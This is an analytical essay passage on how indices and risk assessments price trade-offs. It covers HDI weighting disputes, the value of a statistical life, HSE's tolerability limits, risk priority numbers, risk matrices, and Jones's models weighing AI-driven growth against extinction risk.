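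The economist Sudhir Anand raised a different objection. An extra year of life expectancy added the same amount to every country's index under the old formula, but the new one adds more where income and schooling are high. Anand thought this contradicted the idea that everyone's life has the same value.

Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defended the new formula by separating the question of how good an extra year of life is for someone from the question of who should get it. How good the year is depends on the conditions in which the person lives it, and anyone would rather spend it with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's. Who should get it is a question of fairness between people. If doctors can extend the life of either a middle-aged patient or a very old one by a year, most people would give priority to the middle-aged patient, who has had less life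 so far. Similarly, a country whose people are worse off can have the stronger claim even if the year adds less to its index.

In the 2023 data, an extra year of life expectancy adds 0.0034 to South Sudan's HDI and 0.0048 to Italy's. Someone who wanted the largest total of country scores would therefore help Italy first. Someone who added up the logarithms of the scores, which gives more weight to gains from a low level, would help South Sudan first, because the extra year adds 0.0089 to the logarithm of its score and 0.0052 to that of Italy's. Fleurbaey complains that UNDP publishes the country scores without this second step of combining them, so readers take the list itself for a judgement about priorities.

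Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, examined three ways of making the idea of equal value precise. Each either conflicted with a basic consistency requirement or implied indifference to how life-years are distributed among people.

This answers Anand well, but it does not answer Ravallion's objection. Anand compared a year of life in one country with a year in another, and a separate rule about whom to prioritize can settle that. Ravallion's comparison was between a year of life and 51 cents, both in Zimbabwe. A priority rule can't settle this one because the same people gain the money and lose the year.

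### Whether an index answers for its rates

UNDP can say that the HDI is only a summary, meant to draw attention to health and schooling as well as income. It publishes the components beside the index, so anyone who dislikes the formula can ignore it. No government has faced a choice between 51 cents and a year of life expectancy, and most formulas give strange exchange rates near the edge of their range. Qin and colleagues similarly defended their equal weights for robot software by pointing to the separate scores printed next to the composite.

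In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, Ravallion objected that another UN index, the Multidimensional Poverty Index, adds up "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. In economic theory, market prices are the right weights for household consumption under certain conditions, but no such theory exists for health and schooling. Sabina Alkire, who helped create the poverty index, replied in Oxfam's *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index* that setting prices is also difficult in practice.

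UNDP ranks countries by the HDI, so it is more than a summary. When one country is ahead on income and another on life expectancy or schooling, the exchange rates decide which ranks higher. They also affected which country came last in 2010. Zimbabwe did, but on a plain average of the same components it would have scored about 0.32, above the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 0.29.

Governments also set targets by the index. Zoundi, who works at the UNDP office that produces it, reports that Brunei aims to be among the top ten countries by 2035. Brunei's income is already above the index's limit, so it can climb only through schooling and life expectancy. At Brunei's 2023 levels, one more year of average adult schooling would offset a loss of about two and a half years of life expectancy. Ravallion warned in 2010 that the index valued schooling unreasonably highly, at many times its economic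 return. A ministry that divided its budget to climb the ranking would be applying this exchange rate between schooling and life expectancy, whatever UNDP meant the index to be.

Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, uses "mashup index" for a composite whose maker can choose the components and weights freely, with little guidance from theory. He asks makers of such indices to explain what they are measuring, disclose the trade-offs and test how far the rankings depend on the weights, but not to defend every rate in full. Disclosure seems the minimum for any index maker, because it takes almost no effort and lets readers object. A maker who also ranks countries should be ready to defend the rates that decide the order, including the average rate between countries that are far apart. By that standard, UNDP should have defended its rate between income and longevity in 2010 more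 fully than by remarking that the HDI measures capabilities.

Neither side in the dispute had evidence about which trades Zimbabweans would accept. Fleurbaey suggests gathering such evidence by adding questions about people's circumstances to well-being surveys. He would use the answers to set the weights on income, schooling and longevity, because these weights concern what is good for each person in their own life. He thinks reasoned debate, not the survey answers, should decide how to weigh one person's interests against another's, because that is an ethical question. A composite of capability and safety often raises both questions, because the people a system harms may not be the ones who benefit from its performance.

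## How welfare economics prices a small reduction in risk

The dispute over the Human Development Index lacked evidence of how much people would give up for a longer life. Regulators need that evidence whenever a rule costs money and prevents deaths. US agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL), an exchange rate between money and the risk of death. Economists estimate it from trades that people make or say they would make.

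*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their own risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million. It does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. EPA once proposed dropping the term because it reminded people of a mugger demanding their money or their life. The agency wanted to quote dollars per one-in-a-million reduction in risk instead, which in this example would be $10 per person.

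### Deriving the rate

The standard model treats a person's prospects for the year as a composite of wealth w and the probability of death p. The blog Healthcare Economist writes it as

EU = (1 − p) × u_a(w) + p × u_d(w).

EU is expected utility, u_a(w) is the utility of having wealth w while alive, and u_d(w) is the utility of leaving that wealth to others at death. The exchange rate follows in the same way as the one between capability and safety.

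1. One more dollar raises EU by (1 − p) × u_a′(w) + p × u_d′(w), where u′ is the extra utility from an extra dollar.
2. A small cut in p raises EU by u_a(w) − u_d(w) per unit of probability.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives the wealth a person would give up per unit of risk removed:

   VSL = (u_a(w) − u_d(w)) ÷ ((1 − p) × u_a′(w) + p × u_d′(w)).

Wealth corresponds to the capability score here, and the chance of survival to the safety score. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the slope of the indifference curve between them. It is in the millions of dollars because it is stated per full unit of probability, which is the difference between certain death and certain survival. Each person in EPA's example pays for only a hundred-thousandth of that.

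The slope changes along the curve, so the VSL holds only for small changes in risk. Suppose a person has $1 million, no heirs, and a utility of w^0.1 if alive and zero if dead. The formula gives a VSL of $10 million when the risk is close to zero. The table below shows the most this person would pay to remove a risk and the least they would accept to take one on.

| Risk of death | Would pay to remove it | Payment ÷ risk | Would accept to take it on | Payment ÷ risk |
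|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $10.0 million | $100 | $10.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,955 | $10.0 million | $10,055 | $10.1 million |
| 1 in 10 | $651,000 | $6.5 million | $1.87 million | $18.7 million |
| 1 in 2 | $999,000 | $2.0 million | $1.02 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Certain | $1 million | $1 million | No sum is enough | None |

EPA rules typically change a person's annual risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000, and using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for changes that small causes an error of less than 1%. At a risk of 1 in 10, the VSL no longer describes what a person would pay to avoid the risk or accept to bear it. They can't pay more than their wealth, but the compensation they would demand has no upper limit. Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by the world's population would therefore be a poor measure of the value of preventing human extinction.

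In this formula, the VSL rises with wealth, because a richer person has more to enjoy by surviving and misses each dollar less. It also rises with the risk a person already faces, because money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect, and it is usually small. If the person in the example already faced a 10% risk of death, their VSL would be $11.1 million.

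### Estimating it from wages and surveys

Many estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs require the same skills, but one has an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more a year. A worker who is just willing to take the riskier job has a VSL of $10 million. Researchers fit an equation to data on many workers to predict pay from education, experience, industry and the job's death rate. The VSL is the extra annual pay per unit of annual risk.

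This method can err in either direction. Dangerous jobs are often dirty or noisy too, and if $400 of the $1,000 makes up for that, the true VSL is only $6 million. Workers may also misjudge the danger. If they think the extra risk is 1 in 20,000, they are accepting $1,000 for half the risk, so their VSL is $20 million. People who worry less about danger are more likely to take dangerous jobs, so their pay understates what others would demand. Martínez (2022), in *The value of longevity*, also notes that groups with the same attitude to risk can have different VSLs if their employers pay differently for danger.

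Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying people about what they would pay for a lower risk. Surveys can cover any kind of risk and include retired people, whom wage studies leave out. But respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, and most people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Respondents often offer only slightly more for twice the reduction in risk. If they say they would pay $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $120 to avoid a risk of 2 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million by the first answer and $6 million by the second. In the standard model, the second payment should be almost exactly $200.

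Economists also study what people spend on smoke detectors and safer cars, though buyers may misjudge those risks too. EPA's default value comes from 26 studies, 21 based on wages and five on surveys. The agency therefore values deaths from pollution mostly by the extra pay workers accept for the risk of a fatal accident. It has considered adding a premium for cancer, which people may dread more.

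Before these methods spread, analysts often valued a life by the earnings lost at death, which assigns almost no value to a retired person's life. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 24 benefit-cost analyses that put a dollar value on lives. Fifteen used lost earnings and only seven used willingness to pay. The single values in these analyses ranged from $55,000 to $7 million.

### The values that governments use

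US agencies now use very similar figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values in effect since March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it each year for inflation and income growth. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central value as $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

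The evidence is more uncertain than the agreement between the central values suggests. A rule that costs $18 million per death prevented fails a cost-benefit test at the health department's central value but passes at its high one. Values have differed even within one agency. From 2004 until EPA returned to a single figure, its air office used a VSL about 11% below the agency's official one.

Many health measures extend lives by a few months or years, so the department also derives a value per life-year. An average 40-year-old has 40.7 years left to live. If each future year counts 3% less than the one before, those years add up to 23.1, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000. At a discount rate of 7%, the total falls to 13.7 years and the value of each rises to $1,030,000. In quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a year in poor health counts as less than one.

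| Official value | Amount |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation, VSL, base year 2025 | $14.2 million |
| Health department, VSL, 2026 | $14.1 million |
| Health department, life-year, 3% discounting | $611,000 |
| Health department, QALY, 3% discounting | $726,000 |
| NICE, standard threshold per QALY | £25,000 to £35,000 |

NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines to buy, uses a far lower figure per QALY than the US health department, mainly because the two figures have different purposes. The US figure estimates what people would pay for their own safety. NICE's threshold limits what a health service should pay for a medicine out of a budget that also covers all other care. In principle, that limit should reflect a shadow price, the health that patients would gain if the money were spent on other care instead.

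Politics can also change the threshold. It had been £20,000 to £30,000, and NICE says no earlier government had changed it in NICE's 26 years. In *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) said the increase was part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000, because medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and test. A QALY can therefore be worth up to ten times as much to the NHS if the patient's disease is rare enough, though the difference is public.

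### What 587 life-saving measures cost

Governments also reveal exchange rates through what they pay to save lives, even if they never state them. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 medical treatments, safety devices and pollution controls in the United States. They adjusted the estimates to a common definition, the net cost of a measure divided by the years of life it saves. Their study is the nearest precedent for an audit of the exchange rates implied by benchmark scores.

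The median cost was $42,000 per life-year saved, but some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research, then estimated how many years of life were lost because of this variation. Only 185 of the measures had national data. According to Tengs's account, published by the think tank NCPA, the country spent $21.4 billion a year on them and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved 1,230,000 years, lowering the average cost from about $36,000 per life-year to about $17,000.

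The same $21.4 billion budget could have saved 60,200 more lives a year, according to Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Graham called these lost lives "statistical murder". Alternatively, the country could have saved the same number of lives as it did for $31.1 billion less. That saving is larger than the whole budget, presumably because some of the measures pay for themselves.

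Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that much of this money was never spent. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. The most expensive measure in the larger study, which would have controlled chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, was never proposed. Tengs said the follow-up had assumed no implementation for only 20 measures, so it must have counted at least 59 that EPA never put into effect as at least partly in place. Tengs replied that, according to experts the team had interviewed, firms might have adopted some of them anyway. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would volunteer for controls this expensive. Without the data behind the experts' estimates, the figure of 60,200 is hard to trust.

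The study was also a poor basis for attacks on environmental regulation. By Heinzerling's account, over half of the potential gain came from medicine, and less than 2% could come from moving money within EPA. Some measures appeared several times with very different costs. Arsenic controls at glass plants, for example, were listed at $2.3 million per life-year in one entry and $51 million in another. The calculation also left out the benefits of preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting ecosystems.

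An audit of implied rates needs to separate the measures a government adopted from those it rejected. Adopting a measure suggests the government values a life-year at no less than the measure's cost per life-year saved, while rejecting one because of its cost suggests the government values a life-year at less than that. The $99 billion for chloroform is therefore not evidence of what the government was willing to pay.

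Some inconsistencies remain among measures that were in use. Tengs reported that phosphorus plants had fully adopted controls on radioactive emissions at $5.4 million per life-year. A fifth of black newborns were not screened for sickle cell disease, although screening cost $236 per life-year. At these rates, $45,000 a year would buy about three days of life at the phosphorus plants, or roughly 190 years through screening. Even if the estimate for the plants were a hundred times too high, screening would still save far more life per dollar.

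### Whose money sets the price

Because the VSL rises with wealth, it can make poor people's lives seem less worth protecting. Martínez cites Masterman and Viscusi (2017), who estimate the VSL at $9.6 million in the United States and between $107,000 and $420,000 in low-income countries. Such estimates depend heavily on the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Researchers have proposed values from about 0.5 to 1.4. For a country with a twentieth of US income, an elasticity of 0.6 gives a VSL of about $1.6 million, and an elasticity of 1.4 gives about $145,000.

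One argument for using different values is that people can lose from protection they have to pay for themselves. If the person in the earlier example had $100,000 instead of $1 million, their VSL would be $1 million, and removing a 1-in-100,000 risk would be worth $10 to them. At a VSL of $10 million, removing that risk is valued at $100, so a rule that charges everyone $50 for it passes, but this person is worse off by their own judgement. The argument fails when someone else pays, such as a factory that has to clean up its emissions.

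Within a country, agencies nearly always use one value for everybody. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) describes strong resistance to varying it. In the United States, a proposal to use a higher value for airline passengers, who are richer than average, failed even though the passengers would have both paid the costs and gained the safety. Yet agencies do raise the value over time as incomes grow. The health department raises its VSL by about 1.1% a year for this reason, so it places a higher value on reducing risk for richer people in the future, but not for richer people today.

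Age raises a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that federal guidance from 2003 told agencies not to vary the VSL by age, but to consider also reporting values per life-year. For someone with ten discounted years left, the health department's VSL gives $14.1 million and its value per life-year gives $6.1 million. Heinzerling objects that counting life-years gives older people less protection, and that discounting reduces it further. At the 5% rate that Tengs and Graham used, a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year.

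How to weigh one person's safety against another's remains an ethical question, and Adler and colleagues compare several answers. A utilitarian adds up everyone's expected utility, measured on a common scale, instead of the amounts they would pay. In the earlier example, the person with $1 million has ten times the VSL of the person with $100,000, but preventing the richer person's death adds only 26% more utility. A prioritarian gives extra weight to people who are worse off. One who adds up the logarithms of expected utility counts equal cuts in risk for these two people equally, provided they start with the same risk. Most of the VSL's bias towards the rich therefore comes from measuring benefits in money, and evaluators can correct for it with weights.

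### Pricing life at all

*Priceless* (2004), by the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, rejects the whole practice of pricing risk reductions. They argue that money cannot meaningfully express the value of life, health and nature, and that talk of small risks hides the fact that particular people will die. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and an agency prices that risk at $100 per person, one of them is still expected to die.

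Economists usually reply that a decision about safety implies a price even if nobody states one. Every budget for saving lives is limited, and the point where spending stops implies a rate, as Tengs and colleagues showed. But this does not prove that the decision should be based on the price. Most US environmental laws don't require benefit-cost analysis, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act forbid it. An air quality standard set without a price works like a minimum safety bar, and anyone can calculate its shadow price afterwards. Doing so doesn't weaken the standard, and it can reveal cases like the phosphorus plants and the newborns.

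The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reports that in January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone and considered only the costs to companies. It had previously used a VSL of about $11.7 million. Without a dollar value, preventing these deaths adds nothing to a comparison of dollar totals, just as safety adds nothing to a model's position on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone. Krupnick (2026) criticises the agency's position in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

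### Consent, and who bears the risk

A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to a trade. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* acknowledges that victims of pollution never sell companies the right to harm them, and that future generations cannot bargain at all. It still favours using market trades as a reference point, so that governments have some idea of how much to spend on protection.

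For small risks, the standard model offers some support. The person in the table would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and accept almost exactly $100 to take it on, so it hardly matters who has to pay whom. Real people usually demand much more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, which suggests they care about being asked. The VSL is also an average. If 100,000 neighbours demand $100 on average, some would refuse even $1,000, and a payment based on the average does not obtain their consent.

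People exposed to a risk usually receive no payment for bearing it. A policy passes the benefit-cost test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. Suppose leaving out a filter would save a factory $15 million and cause one expected death among 100,000 neighbours. At a VSL of $14.1 million, leaving it out passes the test, because the owners could pay every neighbour $141 and keep $900,000.

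EPA says analysts typically need to supplement the test with information about who gains and who loses. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) requires an analysis of who gains and who loses alongside its interim values, which are for use until the World Health Organization updates its methods. This matters most when the people at risk are poorer than those who profit. If an analyst adjusted the VSL to the neighbours' income and got $1 million, the factory could justify leaving out the filter if that saved just over $1 million.

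## How risk analysis treats intolerable and catastrophic risks

Under a benefit-cost test, a large enough benefit can justify any risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), instead treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and weighs costs against benefits only for the rest.

### A limit and a price together

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sorts hazards by the chance that they will kill a given person in a year. A chance above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is unacceptable, and the operator must make the activity safer or stop it unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. HSE usually requires no further action when the chance is below 1 in a million. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable".

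The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than an ordinary benefit-cost test, since a measure can be compulsory even if its cost exceeds its benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

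HSE has no formula for cases in between, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures that the agency gave to a public inquiry in 1987. Costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2.26 million. Multiplying that by the inspectors' factors gives a rough exchange rate for each zone:

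| Annual risk of death | What the operator must do | Price per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | Reduce the risk or stop | No upper limit |
| Between the limits | Take every measure that isn't grossly disproportionate | Up to £6.8 million for workers, £4.5 million to £22.6 million for the public |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more | At least £2.3 million in principle, though HSE rarely presses for it |

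UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

1. Over the plant's life, the chance of an explosion is 25 in 100,000, or 1 in 4,000.
2. At the values then in use (£1.25 million per death, £140,000 per serious injury and £11,000 per slight one), the explosion would do £32.8 million of harm.
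3. Multiplying the harm by the chance gives an expected loss of £8,200.
4. The draft considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk.

A quote of £200,000 would not be enough to justify leaving out the precaution, because inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three and £200,000 is less than three times the threshold. The company could not use the calculation at all if the risk were above the tolerable limit or if the precaution were already good practice in its industry.

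The scheme does not prevent as many deaths as possible for the money. The £22.6 million that an operator might spend to prevent one expected death among people at high risk could prevent five among people at low risk. HSE justifies this as fair because it holds that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Under products and harmonic means, a unit of safety is also worth more capability when safety is lower, but the price HSE puts on preventing harm never falls below the full value of that harm.

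The upper limits rarely affect a decision. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related industries died at work, well below the limit for workers of 1 in 1,000. Risktec, a risk consultancy, traces that limit to the death rates in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, and considers it lenient for oil and gas plants.

Cost also affects where HSE sets its limits. It advises against most new housing where a resident's annual risk of death from a nearby chemical plant would exceed 10 in a million, which is a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing site safer.

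An employer can meet a limit on individual risk by spreading the danger among more workers. If a job carries a 1-in-500 annual risk of death, two workers who share it each face 1 in 1,000, but the expected number of deaths is the same. HSE partly closes this loophole by requiring the same precautions however briefly each person is exposed. It also sets a limit for disasters at major industrial sites, where an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

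### The risk priority number

Engineers have also used composite scores with some of the same faults as AI benchmarks. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number, then deals with the failures that score highest first.

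A rare failure that could kill someone might have ratings of 10, 2 and 2. A frequent but trivial one might have ratings of 2, 10 and 2. Both score 40, as do 19 other combinations. Quality Digest (2020) compares a failure rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10. Both score 240, but the first can kill, while the second can at most annoy the customer slightly.

Multiplying the ratings is also mathematically unsound because they are ordinal, meaning they put failures in order but don't measure the distances between them. Suppose two failures both have a detection rating of 2. One has a severity of 4 and an occurrence of 5, so it scores 40. The other has a severity of 3 and an occurrence of 6, so it scores 36. If the designers relabel severity level 3 as 3.5, the severity levels stay in the same order, but the second failure now scores 42 and ranks first.

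If an occurrence rating of 2 meant one failure in a million and a rating of 10 meant one in ten, failures would be 100,000 times as common at the higher rating. The risk priority number, which multiplies the three ratings together, would be only five times as high. If each step on all three scales multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, the sum of the ratings would rank failures by expected harm, but their product would not.

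The older automotive method had an added rule for the worst cases, that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever its risk priority number. SAE International, the engineering standards body, also played down using a threshold on the number as the main reason to act. In 2019 the US and German automotive industry groups, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that dropped the number altogether. In their slides (AIAG and VDA, 2019), the groups objected that the number weighted all three factors equally and could not distinguish between the many combinations that score 80.

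The handbook replaces the number with a table, where a team looks up its three ratings to find a high, medium or low priority for action. According to Quality Digest, severity has the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. The table still produces many ties, because a thousand combinations share three grades. But its designers could choose which combinations to tie, and nobody has to treat the ratings as quantities.

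### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid of frequency against severity, with each cell coloured by level of risk, typically green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations use these grids for risks ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research has tested whether they improve decisions. He showed that they can give very different risks the same rating and rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

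A risk grid with just four cells can rate a hazard higher than another with a greater expected loss. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both are below the line, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.45 has an expected loss (frequency times severity) of about 0.20 and is rated low. A hazard with a frequency of 0.9 and a severity of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.045 but is rated medium.

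Cox found that risk matrices can be worse than useless when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. If each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, for example, every hazard rated low in the four-cell grid has an expected loss above 0.125, and no hazard rated medium does. A team that dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one that chose at random.

Cox also worked out which ways of colouring a risk matrix are consistent with expected losses, a result that Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. If every hazard in a red cell must have a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green one, the matrix can't give red, its top rating, to any catastrophe in the lowest frequency band, however severe. That band starts at zero, so even its most severe cell includes hazards so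 improbable that their expected loss is almost nothing.

Talbot (2018) accepts that risk matrices have many limitations but defends them as a way to keep a workshop on track and focus managers on the highest priorities. That seems reasonable for a first pass over a long list. But to choose between a rare catastrophe and a common nuisance, a team needs at least rough estimates of frequency and loss.

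### Economic growth against human extinction

The value of a statistical life (VSL) holds only for small changes in risk, which is a problem when a catastrophe could kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) therefore works directly with people's utility. In its model, AI makes the economy grow faster, but each year of using it carries some chance of human extinction. Jones asks how long to use it under those conditions.

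1. Using the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the extinction risk per year.
2. Expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. Extinction has a utility of zero.
3. For people who have survived so far, another year adds g × c × u′(c) through growth and subtracts δ × u(c) through risk.
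4. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

   u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is also the exchange rate between the two goods, meaning the percentage rise in consumption that makes up for a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000 per person, so the rate is about 6 today. If an AI adds 10% growth for each 1% of risk, its rate is 10, and society should use it until society's own rate rises to 10. If the same 10% growth comes with a 2% risk each year, the AI's rate is only 5, and society shouldn't use it at all.

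How quickly the exchange rate rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones describes with a coefficient γ. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. At any γ above 1, it does have an upper limit.

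| γ | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

These results assume 10% growth and a 1% annual risk. With log utility, consumption must rise 55-fold before the exchange rate goes from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, the rate rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase is enough.

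Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, with one immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible rewards:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk. On the model's scale, a person's utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the gain from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only one in fourteen.

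Longer lives justify much larger risks, because their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Halving the death rate in this model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. When Jones gives more weight to the future and combines the lower death rate with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even at γ = 3.

The model shows what the answer depends on, but it is a poor guide to how much risk to accept. Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the log-utility answer from 40 years of AI to none. Neither risk would be tolerable under the British limits, since even 1% a year is 100 times HSE's limit for the public.

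Using a single representative person also hides disagreement about the gamble. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption has an exchange rate of 2.5 and would accept an AI that offers 10, while someone with twice the average has a rate of 13 and would refuse it. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, but extinction would also kill those who refused. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points out that the model also assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which the paper calls "a big if", and that a total utilitarian planner makes that decision.

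To that planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones says many people see these as different, which could justify accepting less risk. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause. Its original calculations contained a coding error, and in the corrected version some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

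### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what society should pay to make it safer. His rough answer multiplies three numbers. He assumes that a 1% increase in spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, based on a VSL of $10 million:

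0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

The full model in his draft of March 2025 gives larger figures. In the baseline case, the 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year, though it is zero in a third of them. None of these results account for future generations.

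These percentages appear too high by the draft's own figures. Jones estimates that people would pay about 60% of one year's GDP to remove the avoidable half of the risk. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that half. The mismatch arises because the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it were one.

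Counting all ten years of spending lowers the rough estimate from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year and the baseline recommendation to zero. Spending is justified again if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year. With the original 1% risk and the modest weight Jones gives future generations in one variation, it supports nearly 3%. Jones still concludes in the published chapter that at least 1% a year is justified in most scenarios, even without counting future generations.

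In either version, the result depends heavily on how much risk the money would remove, and there is little evidence about that. If safety research were five times less effective than in the baseline, the optimal spending would be zero even in Jones's calculation.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue more broadly that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more to guard against catastrophes, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They prefer this approach to arguments from the value of the far future, which would also justify imposing extreme burdens on people alive today. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on such arguments.

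### Fat tails

Jones's calculations use a single probability for a single disaster. Often the worst possible outcome is unknown, and the expected loss depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion, and so on, with each loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely as the one before. Each loss adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If each loss were ten times as large but a hundredth as likely, they would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would never exceed about $11.1 million.

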